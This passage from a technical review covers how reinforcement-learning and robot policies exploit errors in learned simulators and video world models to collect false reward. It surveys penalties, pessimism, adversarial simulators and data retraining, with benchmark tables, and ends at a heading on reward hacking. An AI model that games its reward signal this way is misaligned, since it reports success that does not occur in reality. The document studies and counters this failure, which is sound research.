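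The most cautious choice would be to copy the recorded behaviour, but the records often come from mediocre policies or a different task, so the agent has to depart from them to do well. The designer must decide how heavily to penalize those departures.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) adapted MBPO, the short-rollout method described earlier, by replacing the reward r with

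r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. Henaff and colleagues had added a similar term to their driving policy's cost. Yu and colleagues also proved how large the penalty must be to rule out exploitation.

The proof starts from the gap between a policy's imagined and real return. At each imagined step, the simulator may put the agent in a state whose real value differs from that of the true next state, and the gap is the discounted sum of these differences. Suppose that state values lie between 0 and c, and that the error estimate u is never smaller than the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. Each difference is then at most cu. If the penalty at each step is λu, with λ = γc and γ the discount factor, the penalties cancel any false gain, so no policy's penalised return can exceed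 its real return.

Let U(π) be the total discounted uncertainty along a policy's imagined rollouts. The policy π̂ with the highest penalised return then satisfies, for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The factor of 2 appears because the simulator may underestimate π's return by up to λU(π), and the penalty then subtracts λU(π) again. U should be small for the policy that recorded the data, so the learned policy should do at least about as well as that policy. It can also match a much better policy if that policy stays where the simulator is reliable.

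In the maze, no square is worth more than 1, so c is 1 and λ is 0.9. The simulator is completely wrong about the move through the wall, so that move has a u of 1 and a penalty of 0.9. If this is the second of the four moves, discounting reduces the penalty to 0.81, and the return of the false route falls from 0.73 to −0.08. The real route's return stays at 0.39, which makes it the better plan. But if the estimate of u is only 0.3, the false route still looks worth 0.49, and the agent walks into the wall. The agent chooses the real route only when the estimate of u exceeds about 0.42.

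The guarantee therefore depends on u being large enough for every state and action, including those missing from the data, and the data can't confirm this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical estimate has no such guarantee. They train an ensemble of models that each predict a bell curve, and use the largest predicted standard deviation as the estimate. They also tune λ instead of calculating it. Singh's tests on legged robots showed how far such estimates can fall below the true error.

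Yu and colleagues tested the penalty on two tasks that matched the recorded behaviour and two that did not. For the second pair, they took recordings of a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant running forward, then rewarded the cheetah for jumping and the ant for running at a 30-degree angle.

| Task | Return with the penalty | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 6,406 | 6,409 |
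| Walker, walking | 1,916 | 1,421 |
| Half-cheetah, jumping | 4,017 | −981 |
| Ant, running at an angle | 2,531 | 19 |

The penalty made no difference to the running cheetah, but it determined whether the ant did well, since the ant's task required going beyond the recorded data. The result for jumping is less certain, because returns without the penalty varied by more than 5,000 between runs, and MBPO, which also has no penalty, averaged 2,971. The penalty also can't make up for what the recordings lack. With the same recordings, the ant learned to run at 45 degrees but not at 60 or 90.

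### Stopping where the data run out

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) divide all combinations of state and action into known and unknown. They train four networks and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions,

disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖.

If this exceeds a threshold, the simulator sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, where it stays forever and receives a reward of −κ at every step. Otherwise, the simulator makes its usual prediction.

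If the ensemble flags the move through the wall and κ is 1, the false route's return in the maze is −8.1. This hard limit forbids every flagged move, however promising. MOPO's penalty lets the agent take a few doubtful steps if the expected reward is high enough, then return to familiar states. Whether this helps or hurts depends on whether the doubtful passage is real.

Kidambi and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes the simulator's error is at most α for every known combination. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the starting states are known, and the planner finds the best policy in the pessimistic simulator. The loss compared with the best real policy is then at most

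4γh²α + 2h E[γᵀ],

where h is the effective horizon and T is the time at which the best real policy first does something unknown. With a γ of 0.99, returns range from −100 to 100. If the best policy enters unknown territory after 100 steps, the second term is 73, but if it does so only after 500 steps, the term is 1.3. The first term is harder to control. An α of 0.01 makes it 396, almost twice the whole range of returns.

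A better algorithm could not remove the dependence on the data. Kidambi and colleagues construct environments where every method that learns from the fixed dataset loses almost as much performance as their bound allows. In their experiments on half-cheetah, their method reached a return of 6,028 with recordings of a partly trained policy, but only 2,698 with the same amount of data from random behaviour.

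They also compared their method with training in the learned simulator without pessimism. Without it, policies did about as well as those from earlier offline methods, but on three of four simulated bodies their real performance fell after a few hundred updates, which suggests they were exploiting the simulator's errors. With pessimism, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulator never greatly exceeded the real return. Comparing the two returns gives better evidence about exploitation than a high final score does, because it directly measures the gap between simulated and real performance.

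It is less clear which part of the design produced the results. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the released code has no HALT state and uses a considerably different penalty from the published one. The experiments therefore support pessimism in general more than they support this exact design.

The variant in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends an uncertain rollout and sets all later rewards to zero. This is pessimistic only if the agent could otherwise expect positive rewards. If ordinary steps have a negative net reward, the agent has an incentive to end the rollout, as Singh's robot did when the uncertainty penalty outweighed the reward for walking.

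### Training the simulator against the policy

MOPO and MOReL both need a usable estimate of uncertainty. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, avoid this by treating training as a game. The policy tries to raise the imagined return, and the simulator tries to lower it while still fitting the data. In the ideal version, the policy solves

max over π of min over M of Ĵ_M(π),

where M ranges over all simulators whose predictions on the recorded transitions are close to those of the best-fitting one.

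In the maze, the data contain no attempt to cross that stretch of wall. A simulator with a solid wall there fits the data as well as one with a passage, so the worst-case simulator has the wall. The designer doesn't have to know that the wall is in doubt, as they would when randomising a simulator by hand. For the same reason, the worst-case simulator also blocks real passages that the data never show.

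The practical algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit the simulator to the data in the ordinary way.
2. Run the policy in the simulator for two or five steps from recorded states, and use the results to improve the policy and its value function.
3. Adjust the simulator to reduce λV − log P̂, where V is the policy's value in the simulator and log P̂ is the average log-probability of the recorded transitions. Then return to the second step.

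The term log P̂ applies only to recorded transitions, so a small λ leaves predictions there almost unchanged. For other transitions, no term counteracts the pressure to lower the policy's value. If the set of allowed simulators includes the true environment, a policy's return in the worst of them can't exceed its real return. But the algorithm only approximates that worst case.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on 12 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The average score was 69 with adversarial training and 58 without it, though the version without it did best on some datasets. To get the average of 69, the researchers tested policies in the real task and used the best of three settings for each dataset. When they chose the settings from the training results alone, the average was 65.

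The method did much worse on AntMaze, the maze task with the four-legged robot. It averaged 11 over six datasets, while MOPO and MOReL scored 0 on all six. IQL, which doesn't use a simulator, averaged 63. Rigter and colleagues suggest that policies trained in simulators may be too aggressive and collide with walls. If so, none of these forms of pessimism reliably prevented the kind of failure illustrated by the imaginary passage.

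A more limited adversary chooses among existing simulators. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary to pick the worst of three ensemble members at every imagined step, although the agent could still collect data. If the adversary picks at random, this becomes the switching that Kurutach and colleagues used. Neither version helps against errors that all the ensemble members share.

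### Failure with a perfect simulator

If simulator errors cause offline learning to fail, an error-free simulator should remove the problem. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tests this by replacing the learned simulator with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of training unchanged. A perfect simulator has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods become zero, and the methods reduce to the same procedure.

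The table compares this procedure with MOBILE, the strongest penalty method at the time. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" data come from the whole course of that policy's training, and "medium-expert" data come partly from an expert. The last column shows RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned simulator | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
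|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

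Replacing the learned simulator with perfect dynamics cut the score by more than 80 per cent on five of the nine datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which is too strong for half-cheetah, where two of the three scores hardly changed. Still, simulator error cannot explain even one collapse that happens with perfect dynamics.

The explanation concerns states that the agent can reach only in the last step of a short rollout. In a corridor of numbered squares, for example, the data might cover squares 0 to 10, with the agent moving at most one square per step and rollouts lasting five steps. The agent can then reach square 15 only by starting at square 10 and walking straight ahead. The rollout ends there, so no rollout contains an action taken from square 15.

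The value function still has to estimate the value of square 15, because the value of square 14 depends on it. Suppose the true value is 0 but the network's arbitrary first estimate is 50. With a γ of 0.99, updates pass a value of 49.5 to square 14 and eventually 47.5 to square 10. The policy then heads for square 15, but the agent cannot collect data there to correct the estimate. A network's estimate for one square also tends to move with those of its neighbours, so raising the estimate for square 14 can raise the one for square 15 again, and the error can keep growing.

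Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. An online agent drawn to square 15 would go there in reality, record what happened and start later rollouts from that square. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's agent kept collecting real data in this way, which may be why they found that perfect physics helped MBPO learn.

To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple task in which a point moves across a plane. The simulator was exact, but rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The policy improved for about 25 rounds of training, then began to aim for places it had never tried. After about 160 rounds, it reached edge-of-reach states and its performance collapsed. When the researchers inserted the correct values at only those states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states visited, the agent learned the task. This is strong evidence that wrong values at those states caused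 the collapse.

RAVL replaces the penalty on the simulator's uncertainty with pessimism about values. It trains several value functions, usually ten, and updates each one using the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

Qₙ(s, a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The value functions agree at states where rollouts have trained them. They tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, so their minimum is low there. An added term in training keeps them from becoming too similar. RAVL scored at least 76 on all nine datasets with the true dynamics, and roughly matched the best existing methods with a learned simulator.

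### How much of this was exploitation?

The failures that occurred with the true dynamics can't be model exploitation, because the simulator had no errors to exploit. The optimiser is still selecting an overestimate, but that overestimate comes from the value function.

Sims and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains most of the trouble with learned simulators on D4RL. Without a penalty, value estimates on one walker dataset rose above 10¹⁰. Simulated rewards stayed below 10 per step, so with a γ of 0.99, no behaviour in the simulator could be worth more than 1,000. Simulator errors therefore can't explain such high estimates. On the three datasets they checked, simulated rewards were also no higher than real ones. On half-cheetah, for example, simulated rewards averaged 4.89 and real rewards 5.01.

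The comparison of rewards is weaker evidence than the explosion in value estimates. A simulator can predict every reward correctly and still move the agent to the wrong place, for example by letting it pass through a wall. The resulting false value estimate would be ordinary in size and easy to miss beside estimates of 10¹⁰.

If Sims and colleagues are right, methods such as MOPO work partly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the simulator is uncertain, so penalizing uncertainty also keeps the agent away from those states. MOPO's penalty did correlate with the disagreement between RAVL's value functions, but the correlation was only 0.27 to 0.49 across three datasets. MOPO's success with the ant therefore doesn't show that the penalty prevented exploitation, because it may have prevented runaway values instead.

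Edge-of-reach states don't affect the evidence from methods that don't rely on a value function at the end of a short rollout. Ha and Schmidhuber scored their Doom controllers on complete imagined episodes, and Tian and colleagues' planners compared predicted costs directly. The decline that Kidambi and colleagues saw without pessimism is also harder to attribute to edge-of-reach states because, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, they designed MOReL to work without severely shortened rollouts.

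Sims and colleagues treat simulator error as a separate problem. Simulators for the main D4RL tasks are very accurate, so they think this error may matter more on other tasks. On tasks where the agent sees only images, they got better results by keeping the penalty on the simulator's uncertainty alongside RAVL.

### Longer rollouts instead of pessimism

Much longer rollouts give less weight to the doubtful value estimate at the end. With a γ of 0.99, its weight falls to 0.53 after 64 steps and to less than 0.01 after 512. *Why long model-based rollouts are no reason for bad Q-value estimates* (2024) tested the extreme case by replacing the value estimates in an offline method with the returns of long simulated rollouts. This made the method far more reliable than the original, which produced a successful policy in only 3.8 per cent of its training iterations.

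Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use long rollouts to avoid the need for a penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, treats each model in an ensemble as a possible environment and maximises the average return across them. The policy takes what has happened so far as input, so after deployment it can infer which kind of environment it is in.

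An example with two slot machines illustrates NEUBAY's advantage over penalizing uncertainty. The data contain only plays of machine A, which pays out half the time. The ensemble is about ten times as uncertain about machine B, so an agent with a large enough penalty plays A forever. If B pays out 90 per cent of the time, that agent still wins only about 50 of 100 plays, while NEUBAY's agent tries B, sees that it pays better and stays with it. If B is worse, NEUBAY's agent loses a little by finding out.

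On robot tasks, NEUBAY often simulates 64 to 512 steps, but it stops sooner if the ensemble's disagreement is unusually high for the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it doesn't penalize the agent for reaching that point. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it achieved the best results so far on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they greatly overestimated values, which supports the edge-of-reach account.

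The method did best on data from poor policies and on moderately varied data from average ones. But its agent leaves some of the learning until after deployment, when it may have to try unfamiliar movements on a real robot. This is a serious drawback for a designer who chose offline learning to avoid such trials.

### Repairing the simulator with human judgements

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the simulator with judgements about realism. A judge compares two simulated segments and picks the more realistic one. Someone who can't control a robot can do this, because they may still notice when a simulated robot passes through a wall. The judge has to choose by realism, because a judge who picked the more successful segment might favour a robot that took a shortcut through the wall.

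For a segment A, let ℓ(A) be the sum of the log-probabilities that the simulator gives to its transitions. The model of the judge's choice is

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A))).

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to stopping. The formula then predicts that the judge will choose passing through 90 per cent of the time. If the judge chooses stopping, training raises the simulator's probability of stopping relative to passing through.

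Most random comparisons would be wasted on transitions the simulator already predicts well, so RENEW starts more of its segments in states where the members of an ensemble disagree. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave RENEW 1,600 judgements to repair simulators of small mazes. The table shows the percentage of transitions each simulator predicted correctly.

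| Maze size | Before repair | Repair with random queries | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

A program that knew the true next state made these judgements, not people. Judgements also carry much less information than real transitions. A simulator trained from scratch needed about a million judgements to match or beat the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 real transitions.

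Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured errors in the simulator but trained no policy in it, so they haven't shown that the repair reduces exploitation. A policy could still exploit the remaining errors. Targeted queries were less useful in continuous control. On two classic tasks, random queries gave lower errors than RENEW when each query compared two candidates, although RENEW did better on both tasks when each query compared eight.

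Confident errors are especially hard to repair this way. If all the ensemble members predict the imaginary passage, RENEW is unlikely to query the judge about it. Even if it does, the candidates come from the simulator's predictions, so if the simulator gives the passage a probability of 0.99, both candidates in a pair will pass through the wall 98 per cent of the time. When both do, the judge has no better candidate to choose, and RENEW discards the pair.

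## Do robot policies exploit today's video world models?

Robot policies probably exploit today's video world models to some extent, but few experiments have measured this directly. Several robotics groups now train policies inside video generators that predict what a robot's camera will show after each action. These generators often show a robot succeeding when the same actions would fail in reality. A policy could exploit that error, but most studies measure the error without training a policy against it. The best evidence of exploitation comes from a system called WoVR, where a policy's imagined success kept rising while its real success lagged behind, though the policy still became much better at the real task.

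### How a video generator becomes a simulator

Most of the policies in this research are vision-language-action models. These large neural networks take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the toaster", and output a short series of arm and gripper movements. They first learn by imitating demonstrations.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, then improve such policies by trial and error inside a video generator. They start with Wan 2.2, a generator with about five billion parameters, and modify it to take robot actions instead of a text description. Wan is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in several steps until a clear video remains. Training then works as follows:

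1. Give the generator a real camera image of the scene.
2. Have the policy choose a short series of actions based on the latest image.
3. Generate the next few frames from those actions, the first image and the most recent frames.
4. Pass the result to a success classifier, a small network trained on labelled images. If it gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the task is complete, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
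5. Repeat from the second step until the rollout ends. Run a group of such rollouts, then make the actions in the better ones more likely.

The last step uses a method called GRPO, which scores each rollout against the others in its group. In the version that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *HaWMPO*, the score is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. Suppose the robot would miss the object in all eight rollouts of a group, but the generator shows a successful lift in two of them. Those two get a score of 1.62 and the other six get −0.54, so training makes the two misses with false successes more likely. If the generator showed a lift in all eight, no rollout would stand out and the policy would learn nothing. A policy can therefore exploit false successes only if some actions produce them more often than others.

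The classifier can also make mistakes, such as accepting an unfinished task as complete. An imagined success rate reflects both the classifier's errors and the generator's, so a gap between imagined and real success doesn't show which one caused it.

### Why missed grasps turn into successes

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations because researchers collect them for policies to imitate. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that closes its gripper slightly to one side of an object and then lifts its arm. The movement looks almost like a successful grasp, but the object stays on the table. A model trained on few such failures may predict that the object rises with the gripper. This tendency to predict success is called success bias or optimism bias.

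Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, suggest that such a model combines two influences:

P(video | scene, actions) ∝ P_prior(video | scene) × P_residual(video | scene, actions).

The first factor is what usually happens in such a scene, and the second is the effect of the particular actions. If 99 per cent of the training videos end in success, the first factor favours success by 99 to 1. Even if the second factor favours failure by 10 to 1, the model gives success odds of 9.9 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent. The formula is a hypothesis about the cause of the bias, and Yang and colleagues didn't test it by looking inside a model.

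In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the bias using actions they knew would fail. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran each altered version to check whether it failed. On one set of tasks, 484 did. Cosmos Policy, a released model that predicts both future images and the chance of success, gave 79 per cent of these failures a value above 0.5, when failures should get 0. Its average values for successful and failed actions were almost identical.

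### How accurate are current video simulators?

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives a simulator the first image and the recorded actions from a real recording, then compares the simulator's video with what really happened. It contains 335 recordings of two types of robot, and of human hands, picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes, and in those with human operators about 40 per cent of the attempts fail.

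All seven simulators predicted arm or hand movement better than object movement. Duan and colleagues scored how closely the predicted position of each matched its true position, out of 100. Over the first 30 seconds on one robot, Cosmos 3, a video model from 2026, scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the objects. An older simulator, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm's path follows fairly directly from the actions, but the object's path depends on whether the gripper makes contact, and the reward usually depends on the object.

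The next table shows results for the same robot. The outcome score is the share of checks that the predicted scene passed, such as whether the gripper was holding the cup. The position score covers the arm and objects together.

| Simulator | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full episode | Position, first 30 seconds | Position, full episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
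| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 | 29.4 |

These scores measure inaccuracy, not exploitation. The actions came from recordings, so no policy could search for the simulator's errors. The scores also combine errors that help the robot with errors that hurt it. In one example, the robot closed every drawer but the simulator left one open, which would lower a policy's reward if its task was to close them.

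Other researchers have tested whether a simulator can predict how often a policy will succeed. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained its simulator on data from a robot playing with objects by itself, and found a correlation of 0.88 between predicted and real success rates. *ViTacWorld* (2026), which adds touch sensing, predicted success rates with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The average error was 2.4 points for *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), which models failures explicitly.

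*DreamTrue* (2026) finds that success bias inflates the scores of weak policies most. It compares the success rates that an ordinary video simulator predicts for policies with their rates in a physics engine. On a straight line fitted to the results, a policy that always succeeds gets about the right score, but one that never succeeds is predicted to succeed 8.7 per cent of the time, because the simulator shows completed tasks after failed grasps. Additional training on altered actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

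A simulator with an average error of a few points is accurate enough to compare existing policies, but that doesn't make it safe to train in. Training rewards a policy for producing false successes more often, even if they are rare at first.

### Imagined success that outran real success

Jiang and colleagues trained policies in their simulator and tested them throughout training. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard collection of tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm. LIBERO's hand-written physics served as the real environment, and the video generator was the learned copy. The policy started from a single demonstration of each task.

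During the first stage of training, the policy's success rate could keep rising in the generator while lagging in LIBERO. Exploitation would produce this widening gap, since the generator stayed fixed while the policy optimised against it. But the LIBERO rate lagged without collapsing, so the policy was learning useful behaviour as well as benefiting from errors. After Jiang and colleagues retrained the generator on new recordings of the improved policy, the two rates came closer together.

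The evidence is a set of learning curves, with no figure for the size of the gap between the two success rates. Some imagined rollouts started partway through the task, so the rates could differ even with a perfect generator. The growth of the gap is therefore better evidence of exploitation than its size. The curves also can't show whether the policy exploited the generator or the success classifier.

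As one of WoVR's protections, Jiang and colleagues start some rollouts partway through a task, from recorded images taken shortly before the current policy tends to fail. They choose one starting time per task rather than one per recording. Like MBPO's branched rollouts, these rollouts leave less time for errors to build up.

They also made the generator more stable. It always receives the first real image along with its latest frames, which helps keep the scene from changing gradually. During training, they added a little noise to the recent frames so the generator learns to cope with imperfect images like its own. Without either measure, objects drifted or vanished in long videos.

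### Does it matter which policy supplies the data?

WoVR's most useful experiment varied the recordings used to train the generator. The standard procedure starts with 1,500 recordings of the original policy, then adds 1,000 of the improved policy. The table gives success rates on two groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Training recordings for the generator | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
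| None (the original policy) | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,500 from the original and 1,000 from the improved policy | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| The same 2,500, but with all rollouts starting at the beginning | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

Another 1,000 recordings of the original policy raised the average by 1.7 points, while 1,000 of the improved policy raised it by 6.7. The improved policy's recordings cover the states it visits, including any where it benefits from the generator's errors. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters more than the amount, although the results have no error bars. The larger gain may not have come from stopping exploitation, because the new recordings also make the generator more accurate at predicting the policy's ordinary behaviour.

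About four fifths of the total improvement, from 50.0 to 75.8, came without any retraining of the generator. Any errors the policy exploited in that stage didn't stop it from learning. Across all four LIBERO groups, WoVR raised the average from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a video generator, reached 50.9. Training directly in LIBERO with the same number of attempts, 2,500, reached only 44.6, so training in an imperfect video generator was more useful here than a small amount of practice in LIBERO itself.

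The gains carried over to physical robots. On a Franka arm, average success over three tasks rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent, while WMPO reached 64.5. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent, while WMPO reached 18.9. With 30 trials per task, the improvement on the Franka is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the methods on the Piper is less certain.

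### Training on near misses

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also retrains the simulator on the improved policy's behaviour, but focuses on near misses. The team found that Cosmos-Predict 2, a widely used video model, often showed a successful grasp when the gripper was slightly out of place. Near misses like this are common in a policy's own attempts but rare in demonstration datasets, so the team built a dataset of 35,000 simulated attempts at 23 tasks, with both successes and failures. They then added about 50 successes and 50 failures for every new task.

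Their simulator has no separate success classifier. A small added network predicts the reward from the generator's internal representation of the video, and both learn together by minimising

L = L_video + λ Σ (r̂ − r)²,

where r̂ is the predicted reward, r is the recorded one and λ sets the weight of the reward error. This pushes the generator to represent the small differences that separate a success from a near miss. On eight tasks with 50 test rollouts each, the video showed the correct outcome 88.5 per cent of the time and the predicted reward was correct 87.3 per cent of the time.

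About one reward in eight was therefore wrong, and these figures don't show how many of the errors favoured the robot. The reward is also predicted from the video's own representation, so it can't serve as an independent check. If that representation wrongly shows the gripper holding an object, the reward will probably be wrong too. Still, training in this simulator raised success on two real tasks by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points. Retraining the simulator on the new policy's attempts and repeating the process added another 13.3 points on average.

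It's less clear that a policy's own failures are the best ones to learn from. Xu and colleagues compared these failures with their altered demonstrations, using the same number of failures per task. After training on altered demonstrations, the model's average value for successful actions was 0.124 higher than for failed ones, compared with only 0.014 after training on new failures by the policy. An altered demonstration starts from the same scene as a successful one, so the model can't predict its outcome without using the actions.

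This doesn't contradict WoVR, because Xu and colleagues measured how well a model separates success from failure, while Jiang and colleagues measured how well a policy performed after training in a model. A designer could train the simulator on both recordings of the improved policy, which show where that policy goes, and altered demonstrations, which show how much the actions matter.

Teaching a model about failure can also make it too pessimistic. Training on altered demonstrations cut the share of failures rated as likely successes from 80 to 30 per cent, but the share of successes rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 per cent. On a group of longer tasks, the model rated only 2.5 per cent of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99 per cent of successes as failures. A low rate of false successes therefore can't be interpreted without the rate of false alarms.

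### Giving less reward for doubtful videos

HaWMPO leaves the simulator unchanged after its initial training and reduces the reward for rollouts that look unreliable. Chen and colleagues train a separate network to estimate how far each eight-frame piece of generated video would depart from reality. They get its training targets by generating videos from recorded actions and comparing them with the real recordings for appearance, depth, motion and image quality. If H is the estimate, between 0 and 1, the policy receives

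R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the reduction. With an α of 1, a success in a video with an H of 0.8 earns only 0.2.

GRPO limits this protection because it scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. Suppose a group of eight contains one genuine success with an H of 0.1, one false success with an H of 0.8, and six failures. Without the reduction, both successes score 1.62. With an α of 1, the false success drops to 0.20 and the genuine one rises to 2.41, so the policy learns mostly from the genuine one. With an α of 0.3, which worked best on two of the three groups of tasks, the false success still scores 1.34.

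If the group has no genuine success, the reduction has no effect. The false success gets a score of 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change. A policy that hasn't yet learned the task would often produce such groups. Subtracting a penalty, as MOPO does, could push the reward for a false success below that for an ordinary failure, but multiplying by a positive number can't.

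In LIBERO, Chen and colleagues report an average success rate of 63.7 per cent for HaWMPO, compared with 60.9 for their own version of WoVR, which omitted the retraining step. HaWMPO did better on two groups of tasks, but in the main results it did worse on the third, with 61.6 against 64.0. Elsewhere the paper gives 66.2 for that group, so the average is somewhat uncertain. On a real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29, a difference that could easily be chance. Reducing the reward may help, but these results are much weaker than those for retraining on the improved policy's data.

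### Searching for failures instead of successes

A diffusion model can generate many different videos from the same image and actions, depending on the random noise it starts from. If a robot drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height, some of these videos may show a spill and others may not. An ordinary test generates one or a few and can easily miss the spill. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search for the starting noise that leads to the worst outcome. They look for actions a that solve

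min over a of max over ε of C(f(ε, o, a)),

where f is the video generator, o the recent images, ε the starting noise and C a score for how bad the outcome is. A model that understands both images and text supplies this score by judging whether the video matches a description such as "the coffee beans spill". The search adjusts the noise to raise the score, with a second term that keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise. Without that term, the method finds failures that couldn't happen.

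This method resembles the adversarial training in RAMBO, but it leaves the simulator's weights unchanged and searches for unlucky outcomes among those the simulator can already generate. With it, the simulator reproduced 94 per cent of 100 recorded failures by a robot arm, up from 54 per cent. Because every recording was a failure, this test can't measure how often the method raises false alarms. It raised few in a simpler test with a simulated car, where the researchers knew every possible outcome.

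Seo and colleagues then used the method to weight a policy's training examples. Successful demonstrations kept their full weight if they still succeeded under the search, and got a tenth of it if they failed. The policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent over six tasks with 20 trials each. However, the policy imitated real demonstrations and never optimised its actions inside the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method prevents exploitation.

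The method also depends on the simulator having learned about failure. A driving simulator that had never been trained on collisions couldn't produce one, however extensive the search. A simulator with a strong success bias would have the same problem with missed grasps. The search may also exploit the model that judges the videos, raising the score without meaningfully changing what the video shows.

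### Do larger models solve the problem?

The limited evidence suggests that size alone does not remove success bias. Yang and colleagues altered actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or tilting the wrist, and gave them to 12 simulators. The table covers the simulators that take numerical robot actions and gives the percentage of cases in which the video showed the failure.

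| Simulator | 2 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| DreamDojo, further trained on one robot's successes | 23.1 | 12.8 |
| Cosmos, further trained on the same robot | 17.5 | 15.4 |

The larger version was worse in every row. After further training on successes, the smaller DreamDojo showed correct actions succeeding 92 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent, but it became worse at showing failures. Both results fit the idea that these models learn what success looks like without learning what causes it. A larger model trained on the same successes may learn what they look like more thoroughly.

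However, the exact figures are doubtful. The larger DreamDojo apparently showed no failure in 87 per cent of cases with faulty actions, yet it completed only 18 per cent of tasks with correct ones, and it is hard to see how faulty actions could succeed so much more often. The score may partly measure how little the video changes when the actions change. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues tested similarly altered actions, some only mildly changed, on one group of tasks, 71 per cent still succeeded. Some of the successes counted as false in the table may therefore have been correct predictions.

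Larger simulators may still be better for training policies. WoVR's generator has about four times as many parameters as WMPO's and led to better policies, but its design and training also differ, so it's unclear how much size contributed.

Newer systems also have this problem. *DexWAC* (November 2026) trains policies for dexterous robot hands in a learned model adapted with only 50 recorded attempts per task. Average success on two-handed tasks rose from 47.8 to 52.9 per cent, but some skills got worse, and the policy collapsed under the original settings of one training method. The paper attributes such failures to policies favouring outcomes that look rewarding in the model but can't happen physically. It reports that this was worst when the robot generated several possible actions and chose the one with the highest predicted value, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. This is the researchers'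 interpretation, not a measurement of how far imagined success exceeded real success.

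## Is this the same problem as reward hacking?

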